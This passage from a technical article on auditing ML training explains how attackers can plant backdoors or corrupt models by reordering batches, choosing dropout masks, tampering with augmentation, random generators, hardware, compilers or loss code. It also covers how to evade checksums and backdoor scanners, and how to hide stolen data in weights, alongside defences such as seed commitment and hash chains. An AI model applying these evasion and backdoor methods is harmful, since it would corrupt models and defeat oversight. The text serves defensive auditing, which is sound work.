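where σ and μ are the spread and mean of the gradients, and m and M are the smallest and largest second derivatives. If M is twice m, the spread has to be at least 1.77 times the mean. Suppose the gradients of single examples have a spread of 5 times their mean. Random batches of 32 have a spread of only 5/√32 = 0.88 times the mean, so reordering them falls short of the condition. An attacker who sorts the examples first and then cuts the list into batches keeps nearly all of the original spread.

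Reordering looks much weaker in the paper's appendix. In the runs in the table, the attacker replayed stored batches, so the image models saw the same groups of pictures, cropped and rotated in the same way, in every epoch. When the attacker drew fresh batches and fresh crops each time and only sorted them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 1.6 points. Most of the damage from reordering seems to come from the repetition. Reshuffling still severely damaged training with fresh data, leaving accuracy at 10.6–35.2% across all the batch sizes tested.

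The replayed runs also looked healthy during training, because training accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% to more than 99%. An engineer would have needed a separate test set to see the harm. The attack does not have to last long. In another experiment, the attacker interfered only in epoch 10. In the worst case, every batch contained a single class, and this held the model back for more than 90 epochs.

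### Backdoors made from clean data

An attacker who controls which examples go into each batch can produce an update similar to one from ordinary data poisoning, without altering any examples. The update rule uses only the batch's combined gradient, so the attacker can pick unaltered examples whose combined gradient is close to the one that altered examples would give.

In the one-weight model w·x at w = 1, a poisoned example with input 2 and target 4 has the gradient (2 − 4) × 2 = −4. If the clean dataset contains an example with input 4 and target 5, that example has the same gradient, (4 − 5) × 4 = −4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, either example moves the weight to 1.4, but nobody inspecting the clean one would find anything wrong with it.

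To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues added a trigger to some images and computed the gradient the altered batch would produce. They then drew 300 random batches of clean images and trained the model on the one whose gradient was closest to it. Most models learned the trigger after three to five such batches.

The best attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 91% ± 13 with access to the model and 68% ± 19 without it. Training on images that really contained the trigger gave a success rate of over 99%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of an untampered model.

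Those results are for a flag-like pattern across the whole image. A trigger of nine white lines reached only 22–34% when the attacker had access to the model and 16–18% without it, compared with about 10% for an untampered model. Larger batches also weakened the flag attack when the attacker had access, from 91% at 32 images to 69% at 128, but there was no such trend without access. The experiments show that an attacker can plant a backdoor using only clean data, but they are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a large language model.

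Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, gives a simpler example. A lender could assemble a representative dataset for a credit-scoring model, train first on ten rich men and ten poor women from it, and rely on the bias from those first steps to carry through the rest of training. The example is hypothetical, and later batches might undo much of the bias, but an auditor who sees only the dataset can't rule out such a scheme.

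Gradient matching also makes training records weaker evidence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the method to "forging", in which someone finds examples in a different dataset that produce nearly the same update. A plausible sequence of weights therefore doesn't prove which data produced it, unless something else links the data to the run.

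### Choosing which neurons to drop

Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training examples. During each forward pass it sets a random share of a layer's values to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. The pattern of zeros is called the mask. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) studied an attacker who can choose only the mask.

Suppose a layer produces the values 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and the dropout rate is one half. A normal mask drops two of them at random and doubles the others. The attacker always drops the two largest, which leaves 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.2. Half the values are zero and the others have doubled, so a program that checks only the dropout rate and the scaling will accept the result. But the network can't learn, because the neurons that responded most strongly never get an update.

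Two other attacks target one class of images. Sample dropping sets all the layer's values to zero for examples of that class, so the model almost never learns from them. Neuron separation reserves a tenth of the layer's neurons for a few examples from the class and drops those neurons for all other examples. The reserved neurons then bias the finished model towards that class.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, where the target class was apples. Recall is the share of apple pictures that the model labels as apples. Precision is the share of pictures labelled as apples that really show apples.

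| Mask | Overall accuracy | Recall for apples | Precision for apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.9% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Largest values dropped | 1.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sample dropping | 59.7% | 0% | Undefined |
| Neuron separation | 61.2% | 98.0% | 47.1% |

With neuron separation, more than half the pictures that the model classified as apples showed something else, yet its overall accuracy was slightly above the average for honest runs. This comparison uses the attacker's best run, which is reasonable for an attacker who can train several times and choose which model to deliver. On CIFAR-10, precision for the target class fell from 84.6% to 65.1%, but on handwritten digits it fell only from 97.9% to 95.6%. Showing ten examples to the reserved neurons in a single early epoch was enough to reduce precision on CIFAR-10 by about 20 percentage points.

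The attacker has to choose the dropout masks carefully. When Yuan and colleagues dropped the first half of every batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 3 points. Dropping the largest values did much less harm at a dropout rate of 0.1 than at 0.5, so the attack is better suited to networks with heavy dropout.

They argue that recording every mask would add too much overhead, and that a cloud provider could blame chance for any suspicious one. Chance is not a convincing explanation for the cruder attacks. In a layer of 100 neurons with a dropout rate of one half, a random mask would drop exactly the 50 largest values about once in 10³⁰ passes. Neuron separation is also detectable, because random masks drop each neuron for about half the examples, whereas the reserved neurons would be dropped almost every time. One counter per neuron would reveal this with little overhead, provided that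 a program outside the dropout code keeps the count.

### Tampering with augmentation and the generator

Data augmentation randomly alters training examples, for instance by cropping or rotating pictures, to give the network more variety. The routines usually come from an outside library. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, planted backdoors through augmentation without changing the stored dataset. They used three kinds of augmentation: simple image transforms, images made by a generator network, and combinations of existing images.

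An attacker could do harm with a small change to a rotation routine. Suppose the routine normally picks an angle at random, and an altered version picks exactly 15 degrees whenever the label is "cat" and avoids that angle otherwise. The original routine could have made every one of these pictures, but the network may learn that a 15-degree tilt means "cat". The reordering results on CIFAR-10 hint that merely freezing the random choices can also do harm. With batches of 32, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points when the attacker replayed old batches and crops, and by about 1 point or less when he drew new ones.

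An attacker can also alter the random number generator that supplies these routines, without changing the routines themselves. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) changed one bit in every 64 that the generator produced. They attacked randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how far someone could alter the input before the model's answer changed. The altered generator made that estimate wrong by a factor of up to 81 and still passed NIST's standard randomness tests at their default settings.

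This experiment didn't attack the training loop, so the factor of 81 doesn't measure how much a bad generator would harm training. But controlling a single bit could be enough to choose dropout masks. Programs commonly convert a 64-bit random number into a fraction between 0 and 1. At a dropout rate of one half, the program only checks whether that fraction is below 0.5, which depends only on the leading bit. Yuan and colleagues suggest attacking dropout through the generator but leave it to future research. Their own attack replaced the dropout code, a change that a hash of the installed files would reveal.

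### Deriving every choice from one seed

The team can derive all the random choices from a seed that it commits to before training. Each choice then has one correct value, so an attacker cannot pass off a different value as chance.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tie the seed to the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The trainer joins the training examples and a 32-bit number into one string and hashes it to get a random seed. He chooses the number, so he can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn the seed into the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order. The trainer also can't design examples to produce a chosen gradient, because he has to fix the data before he knows the weights the model will have when it trains on them.

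The same seed, s, can govern dropout and augmentation. It is best to derive a separate seed from it for each purpose and step, for example by hashing s with the word "dropout", the step number and the layer. An auditor can then recreate the dropout mask for step 10,000 without replaying the earlier steps. A run that restarts after a crash also continues in the correct order. If the seed came from the clock instead, an insider could get a new order each time by crashing the run.

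### Who must not choose the seed

Nobody who could gain from a particular order should choose the seed. This rules out the people who write the training code, the people who run it and any outside provider. The seed should also stay secret from anyone who can still change the data.

The 32-bit number r in the formula lets a trainer search for a bad order, just as he could search for bad initial weights. Suppose half of a large dataset is one kind of example, and the trainer wants the first 20 examples all to be of that kind. A random order does this about once in 2²⁰ (roughly a million) tries. Since r has 2³² possible values, about 4,096 of them would produce such an order. He can find one by computing only the start of each order, without training anything.

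A data supplier can run the same search if he delivers last and knows r and the other hashes. He adds a space to one document, recomputes the seed, checks the resulting order, and repeats until he gets one he likes. As with the initial weights, the team can prevent this by taking r from a public random number drawn after it has committed to the data. If the team needs several runs, it can number them in advance, hash each run's number with the public random number, and keep a record of every run so that nobody can quietly discard the ones he didn't like.

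Attackers can exploit a predictable data order even when nobody chose it. *Fun-tuning* (2025) found that a commercial fine-tuning service shuffled all datasets of the same size in the same way. The attackers submitted examples with progressively more corrupted answers, used the rising losses to work out the shuffle, and reused the result in later requests. A data supplier who knows the order can likewise decide which of their examples come first or share a batch.

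An attacker can also introduce a chosen seed through code review. In a comment under the blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a reader imagines a code change titled "make training more reproducible" that adds one line setting a fixed seed. Most reviewers would welcome it. The training program should therefore read the seed from the approved run specification and not start if the code sets a different one.

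### Checking what the network received

A committed seed shows what the order should have been. To record what the network actually received, the training program should hash each batch together with the previous hash, just before the forward pass, forming a chain. The hashing has to happen after augmentation, because a hash of the stored pictures would not reveal a malicious rotation.

An auditor uses the committed data and seed to recreate the order, the augmented batches and their hashes on a second machine. As with the initial weights, she needs the same software versions and independently verified packages. The first hash that differs identifies the step where the run stopped following the specification.

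Hashing the data takes little time. Choi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model for 18,000 steps with 491,520 tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch. At four bytes per token, a batch is about 2 megabytes. At a gigabyte a second, hashing a batch would take about 2 milliseconds, and hashing the whole run about 35 seconds. The auditor also has to read and prepare the data again, which takes more work for pictures or video than for text.

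Checking a batch takes so little work that an auditor can practically check every one instead of a sample. If an attacker replaced 5 of the 18,000 batches, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have about an 8% chance of finding at least one of them. Dropout masks are bulkier, so a team may prefer to hash them all and recreate only some. A sample of 300 steps has a 95% chance of including a bad mask if 1% of the steps have one, but it would probably miss an attack confined to a few steps.

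The chain of hashes is only as reliable as the program that computes it. If an attacker can change a batch after it is hashed but before the forward pass, the record won't show the change. However, somebody can later use the recorded batches to replay selected steps and compare the resulting weights.

Defenders can check for tampering without the seed by measuring how much the average loss varies between batches. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of random batches of 32 should have a standard deviation of 1/√32, or about 0.18. If an attacker has sorted the examples by loss before batching them, the averages will vary almost as much as the single losses, with a variance up to 32 times too high.

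Reordered batches have a normal spread, so the monitor has to check their sequence. Ten batches in random order will have steadily rising losses about once in 3.6 million (10!) tries. The attacker sorts by his own network's losses, so the victim's losses will follow the pattern less closely, but a test over hundreds of batches can detect a weak trend. The program already computes these losses, so the check adds almost no computation. It would probably miss a clean-data backdoor that takes only five batches. It will also raise false alarms if the team deliberately moves from easy examples to hard ones or groups texts of similar length, so the specification should record any such rule.

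Even if nobody hashed the batches, saved checkpoints contain some evidence of their order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on others, and that this advantage fades. Their test takes examples that the trainer says were used between two checkpoints and measures how much the model improved on each, relative to held-out data. It then counts how many improved by more than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order is false, each example has a one-in-two chance of beating that median, and a count of 70 or more in a sample of 100 would occur about once in 25,000 tries.

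This check and the other checks for missing data add about 1.3% to the run's computation when the auditor tests 1% of the examples. The check can place an example only between two checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart in the GPT-2 run, so an attacker could sort the batches within each interval without affecting the check's result. The protocol also doesn't detect small additions to the data, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its examples during training and nobody can commit to them beforehand.

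## Checking the forward pass

The batch hashes record what entered the network. The forward pass turns each batch into predictions, one layer at a time. A layer's activations are its output values after ReLU or a similar function. They become the next layer's input, and the backward pass needs them to compute the gradient.

A wrong activation spoils one answer in a finished model, but in training it also changes the gradient, and the update carries the error into the weights. Suppose a fault in the first step of the one-weight model turns the prediction from 2 into 6. The gradient becomes (6 − 3) × 2 = 6 instead of −2, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.4 instead of 1.2. Even if the hardware works perfectly at the next step, the model now predicts 0.8.

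Correct steps can repair a single accidental fault. Three of them bring this weight to 1.26, slightly past the value the faulty step should have produced. Faults that recur on chosen examples are more dangerous, because the network learns from them as if they were a real pattern in the data.

### Planting a backdoor with hardware faults

*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor by disturbing the forward pass during training. The attacker watches the training examples and disturbs the chip when it processes one from a chosen class, such as the digit 8. The disturbance, such as a brief change in voltage, makes the processor skip an instruction, so a ReLU outputs zero whatever its input. The label is still 8, so the later layers learn to predict 8 when the affected neurons output zero.

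After training, the attacker builds an input that silences the same neurons, without touching the hardware. For example, a neuron with weights (0.5, −1) and bias 0.1 is silent for the input (0.2, 0.9), because 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.7, which is negative. Each affected neuron adds one such condition, and a standard solver searches for a picture that meets them all. The picture can look like an unrelated icon with some noise added.

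The attacker needs physical access to the training machine or a remote way of causing faults. He must also know which example the chip is processing, and later learn the weights of the affected neurons. He doesn't have to change any data or code.

Breier and colleagues simulated the faults in software on small networks trained to read MNIST digits, disturbing half the training images of the target class. With as few as 25 of the 128 neurons in the first hidden layer affected, the attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without the attack. In a small convolutional network, the attack worked for 8 of 12 pictures with a fifth of the ReLUs affected and for all 12 with two fifths affected. With more than two fifths affected, the solver found no picture that met all the conditions.

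MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so faulting 25 neurons on half the images of one digit takes about 75,000 well-timed faults per epoch. This is easy in a simulation, but hitting the right ReLUs would be much harder on a real server, where a GPU computes thousands of them at once.

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to larger image networks during fine-tuning. It replaced the solver with a gradual optimisation that changes a normal photograph almost invisibly. The attacker needs the model's code and all its weights. During fine-tuning, the attacker silences every ReLU in the chosen layer for some of the target images. The best success rates were 98.3% on VGG-19, 97.9% on ResNet-50 and 88.9% on DenseNet-121, and accuracy fell by at most 0.8% on average. Retraining the model on the attack images with correct labels cut the success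 rate to about 5%, but the defender has to know which images to make.

*An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (Al-qudah, Aloqaily et al., 2023) describes an attack with a similar aim that alters the training images in memory between epochs, rather than the activations. The attacker needs access to that memory but no knowledge of the network. In each round, the attacker picks 5% to 20% of the images and either pastes in a patch from another picture or replaces the whole image, leaving the labels unchanged. The changes accumulate, so if 20% of the images are altered after every epoch, about 87% will have changed by the tenth.

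In tests on three networks that recognise people by their irises, the attack lowered the networks' average confidence in their answers by 15% to 25%, but lowered their F-score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by only 1.2% to 1.9% on average. The attack has no target class, so it degrades the model without letting the attacker choose a particular answer. The chain of batch hashes would reveal the attack at the first altered batch.

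### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker without physical access to a machine may still be able to run a program on it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another user. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that this works on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flips can lower a model's accuracy by up to 80%.

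NVIDIA recommended switching on error-correcting memory to counter Rowhammer, as it typically repairs one flipped bit in a stored word and detects two. In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu, Rajeev and Saileshwar produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks, including groups that error correction could not repair. On four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), an ordinary user's program could take full control of the host computer, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The attacker could then alter any step of the training loop. Large training runs mostly use server GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM, so these results matter most to teams that train on workstations or rent shared ones.

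Memory faults can also plant backdoors. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used temporary changes to weights in memory to leave a permanent backdoor in the trained model. Cai and colleagues also described flipping selected bits in a clean public model so that it acquires a backdoor during fine-tuning. A hash of the downloaded file would still match, because the attacker changes only the copy in memory.

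### How often hardware makes silent errors

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware gives a wrong result without any error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during its Llama 3 training to such errors, or one every nine days, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

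*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures from ByteDance, which monitored 35 million GPU-hours of its training and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so a count like Meta's, which includes only interruptions, probably misses most cases. The rate fell as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

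Testing the hardware beforehand isn't enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Some GPUs fail only on certain numbers, while others pass when new and then wear out. About 40% of the defects appeared around a year after installation.

The training loss is also an unreliable sign of hardware faults. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on 15 faulty servers and on healthy ones. During pretraining, the loss curves were nearly identical, while the weights drifted steadily apart. Most models fine-tuned on faulty servers answered questions about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, and the differences resembled those from changing the random seed. But on one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model got every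 test question wrong. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training already is.

Corruption is also hard to tell from a bug or sabotage. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint and the loss spiked in six of them, at different steps. An insider who occasionally flips a sign could produce a similar pattern. To separate the causes, the team can fix all random choices and the order of arithmetic, then repeat the suspicious step on other machines. If the error occurs on only one GPU, the hardware is the likely cause, but if it occurs on every machine, the team should examine the software. Zheng and colleagues measured no meaningful slowdown from this kind of deterministic training.

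### Computing the same thing twice

The most direct way to check an activation is to recompute it. Many training programs already do this, because they discard activations to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass. Lei and colleagues use bitwise exclusive-or (XOR) to combine the numbers in each version into a short fingerprint. Comparing these fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents, as well as an ordinary software bug that was overwriting memory.

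A plain XOR fingerprint is designed to catch accidental errors. An attacker could flip the same bits in two numbers, or swap the numbers, without changing the fingerprint. A keyed hash, which the attacker can't predict without a secret number, would prevent this but take somewhat longer to compute. Both runs of the forward pass also normally use the same GPU and software, so the check will miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer twice.

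Checking only the most sensitive operations takes less compute, but the team has to know which ones they are. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at different points in two small language models during training. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly each token attends to the others, barely moved the loss when they occurred but left the largest difference at the end. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would therefore have reason to target queries and keys.

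Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice. For the rest of the forward pass, they measure how much selected layers enlarge or shrink the activations and compare each GPU with the median of the others. The whole system, which also protects the gradients, slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. The comparison between GPUs raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It was much less sensitive to small faults, as the table shows.

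| Corrupted activations | Detected on Llama 3.2-1B | Detected on Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| 100,000 | 41 of 48 | 32 of 48 |

After an alarm, the program can hold back the weight update and repeat the step. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that recomputing the latest step limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating the step on a second GPU is safer, because the fault may recur on the first. Lei and colleagues traced every confirmed incident to a GPU that failed again, after anything from seconds to days.

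### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the computation in the forward pass is matrix multiplication, and a program can check a product without computing it again. Suppose a GPU returns C as the product of A and B. In Freivalds' test, the program chooses a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are equal for every r.

Take these matrices, with the last entry of C changed from the correct 50 to 51:

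```
A = [ 1  2 ]    B = [ 5  6 ]    C = [ 19  22 ]
    [ 3  4 ]        [ 7  8 ]        [ 43  51 ]
```

For r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), so A(Br) is (41, 93). But Cr is (41, 94), which reveals the error. There are only four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
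| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, whatever the product's size. If one entry of C is wrong and every element of r is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry, changing that element from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices detects the error. The miss probabilities of independent trials multiply, so 20 trials all miss a wrong product at most about once in a million.

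For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications. One trial takes about 50 million, so 20 trials add about 1.5% to the arithmetic. Reading the matrices from memory again adds more time.

Lei and colleagues use a simpler version, in which r is always a vector of ones, so the program compares the sum of each row. This works well for catching accidental errors, but an attacker who knows r can make changes that cancel. If he changes the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (42, 51), its sum is still 93. With r = (1, 0), the test would compare 43 with 42 and detect the change. To guard against an attacker, the program should draw r from a generator he can't predict or control, and only after the GPU has delivered C.

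### The tolerance that rounding forces

On real hardware, the two sides rarely match exactly. Large models commonly use bfloat16, a number format with only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so rounding shifts a value near 50 by up to 0.125. In a row of 4,096 such values, these shifts typically add up to about 4.6. The tolerance has to be larger than that, so the test would miss a change from 50 to 51.

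Ma and colleagues found that checksums couldn't detect faults reliably and recommended recomputation instead. The low precision probably explains much of this result. GPUs usually add up a product in the more precise float32 format and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Lei and colleagues take the checksum before that rounding. In their tests, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded values to detect them at a comparable rate.

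The program still treats a large difference only as a suspected fault. It saves the relevant row, repeats that part of the product when the GPU is idle, and reports a fault only if the bits differ. Together with the fingerprints, this slowed training by an average of 1.6% to 2.4% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. In production, checking only a sample of the products kept the slowdown to 0.86%.

An attacker can alter the training result while staying below the tolerance. For example, adding 0.01 to every prediction of the one-weight model makes it converge to 1.495 instead of 1.5. Rounding errors tend to average out over many steps, but deliberate errors that always go in the same direction don't.

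The test also covers only the multiplication. If an attacker has flipped a weight in memory, the GPU correctly multiplies the wrong matrix and the test passes, so the program should hash the weights between updates. The fault that Breier and colleagues used occurs in the ReLU, after the multiplication, so every checksum would still match. Checking that each ReLU output equals the larger of zero and its input would detect this fault, with only one comparison per value.

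### Changing the computation itself

An attacker can also change which operations the network performs. Suppose he adds a branch to the one-weight model:

w·x + 10·ReLU(x − 100)

For the training input x = 2, the branch contributes nothing to the prediction or the gradient, so the weight converges to 1.5, exactly as it would without the branch. For x = 101, the branch adds 10 to the output, even though every product and ReLU is correct. Retraining the model on clean data won't remove the backdoor, because the branch has no trainable weights.

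The code hash will also match if the branch was already in the code when the team approved it, so someone has to read the model definition and ask what each operation is for. This is manageable for a standard design but harder for a new one with many custom parts.

A compiler can introduce the same change without altering the model definition. It translates the definition into GPU instructions, and normally merges and reorders operations to make them faster. A tampered compiler could insert the extra branch, or silence chosen neurons whenever the label is 8. Breier and colleagues note that software could also plant their backdoor, without the difficult timing. Recomputing the activations wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the compiled program would produce the same wrong values each time, even on a second machine with the same compiler.

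### Comparing with a slow reference

To check the compiler, the team can run some batches through an unoptimised reference version of the model, which PyTorch can execute one operation at a time without compiling it. The reference should run on a separate machine with independently verified libraries, using the same weights, batch and dropout masks as the real training job. The team then compares the reference's activations with those recorded from the real job, layer by layer, and starts investigating at the first layer with an unexplained difference.

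If the reference takes ten times as long as a normal step and the team checks one step in a thousand, the checks add about 1% to the computation. Recording the activations takes extra time and storage, and may require changes to the compiled program. The team should make sure the version it checks is still the one that does the training.

The comparison needs a tolerance too, since an uncompromised compiler may add numbers in a different order. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. The team can estimate the normal range of differences by comparing several uncompromised builds beforehand, but an attacker can hide a small change within that range.

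Tampering that teaches the network something through its training examples has to affect the forward pass on those examples. Half the images of one digit make up about 5% of MNIST, so a random sample of 100 images would include at least one more than 99% of the time. But a compiled branch that responds only to an input value above 100 would stay inactive unless a checked batch contained such a value. Comparison with the reference also can't reveal a branch in the approved model definition, because the reference would execute that branch too.

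## Checking the loss and the reward

Every gradient in a training step comes from one number, the loss. An attacker who controls the few lines of code that compute it can therefore steer every parameter in the network without changing the data, the network's design or the update rule.

These lines have had little testing. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) examined the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub at the time. Each contained several loss computations for particular image and language tasks, and the automated tests checked only the shape of the loss, meaning how many numbers came out. In the one-weight model, a loss of 500 instead of 0.5 would have passed such a test.

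### A backdoor planted by the loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exploited this gap to plant backdoors. They call their attack blind because the attacker only contributes code to a library that other people use. He has to know roughly what task the model will learn, but he never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. At each step he attacks, his code does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary loss.
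2. It copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger and replaces their labels with the ones the attacker wants.
3. It runs the model on these copies and computes a second loss.
4. If the attacker wants to evade a particular backdoor detector, it computes a third loss that penalises whatever the detector looks for.
5. It returns a weighted sum of the losses:

ℓ = α₀·ℓ_main + α₁·ℓ_backdoor + α₂·ℓ_evasion

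Everything after that runs normally. The triggered examples exist only inside the loss code, so the dataset's hash and the chain of batch hashes both match.

The attacker can't reliably choose the weights α in advance. If the backdoor gets too little weight, the model won't learn it, and if it gets too much, accuracy on ordinary inputs drops. The right balance depends on data and a model that he never sees, and no fixed balance need be the best one throughout training. His code therefore calculates the weights during the run. It computes a separate gradient g for each loss and picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

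minimise ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖², where no α is negative and they add up to 1

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for the main loss and (−2, 1) for the backdoor loss. Equal weights of 0.5 give a combined gradient of (−0.5, 0.5). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the update lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.15 but raises the main loss by about 0.05. Weights of 0.7 on the main loss and 0.3 on the backdoor loss give the shortest combined gradient, (0.1, 0.3), and the update then lowers both losses by about 0.01.

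The table shows some of the results. An arrow leads from the clean model to the backdoored one.

| Task | Trigger and effect | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern: "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel: "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern: multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
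| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel: identify the person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood": positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The face-counting model learned to recognise four people, using the same output labels it normally used for counting. The film-review backdoor responds to any review that mentions the name, so it needs no tampering with the input.

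Calculating the weights during the run helped less than one would expect from the argument for it. On the two-digit task, with one backdoor for adding and one for multiplying, ordinary accuracy was 94.5% when each loss had a fixed weight of one third, compared with 96.0% for calculated weights. (The paper's text puts the gap at 3% or more, but its own figures show 1.6 points.) With fixed weights, the backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time. An attacker with a simple aim could probably succeed by guessing the weights, with some luck.

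The attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes to each step it touches. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, so an attacked step would take as long as 8 forward passes instead of 3. The attacker can limit the slowdown by waiting until the model is close to convergence or by attacking only some of the batches. During training from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, the attack code did nothing until the loss fell below 2. For the film reviews, attacking a tenth of the batches lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

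By adding the third loss, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also got their object-recognition backdoor past several scanners that check finished models. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Their largest model had 82 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models, but the method does not require a small model.

### Loss terms that store the training data

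Malicious loss code can also steal data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that trains a model on private data using somebody else's code. The code's author can't communicate with the machine it runs on, and the company erases everything except the model after training. The author can therefore get the data out only by hiding it in the model, which must still pass the company's tests.

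He can hide it using a regulariser, an extra loss term that normally keeps the weights small. One version stores a secret bit in the sign of each weight. It writes each bit as s = +1 or −1 and adds this penalty to the loss:

P = (λ/n)·Σᵢ max(0, −wᵢsᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that has the right sign adds nothing to the sum. A weight of −0.3 that should be positive adds 0.3, and the gradient pushes it upwards until it crosses zero. When the attacker gets the model, he reads the data from the signs of the weights. A model with 100 million weights can hold 12.5 megabytes this way, or about 6,000 pages of plain text.

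If the attacker can only query the model, he can use malicious augmentation code instead. It adds made-up inputs to the training data, with labels that encode the secret. The attacker later queries the model with the same inputs and reads the secret from the labels it returns.

Later attacks recover whole training examples. In *Transpose Attack* (2023), the altered code trains one set of weights for two tasks. The network does its official task when run forwards, but reproduces training images when run from output to input with the rows and columns of each weight matrix swapped. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024), a tampered loss or poisoned data teaches the model to output a stored example when the input contains that example's index number as a trigger. The paper also suggests a legitimate use, proving that somebody trained a model on data without permission.

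### Checking the loss

The quickest check is to compute the loss before the first update. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An untrained network normally gives each of the C classes about the same probability, so p is about 1/C and the loss is about ln C. This is 2.303 for 10 classes and 6.908 for 1,000. If the loss is 23 for a batch of ten examples with 10 classes, the program is probably adding up the losses instead of averaging them.

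This test would miss the blind backdoor. On an untrained network, the backdoor loss is also about ln C, and so is the weighted sum, because the weights on the losses add up to 1. The test would find the storage penalty only if the penalty was strong. If the initial network weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and about half have the wrong sign, the penalty adds 0.02λ to the loss, so λ = 10 would raise the loss from 2.303 to 2.50. The test also doesn't work for most fine-tuning, because the model's predictions are already far from uniform.

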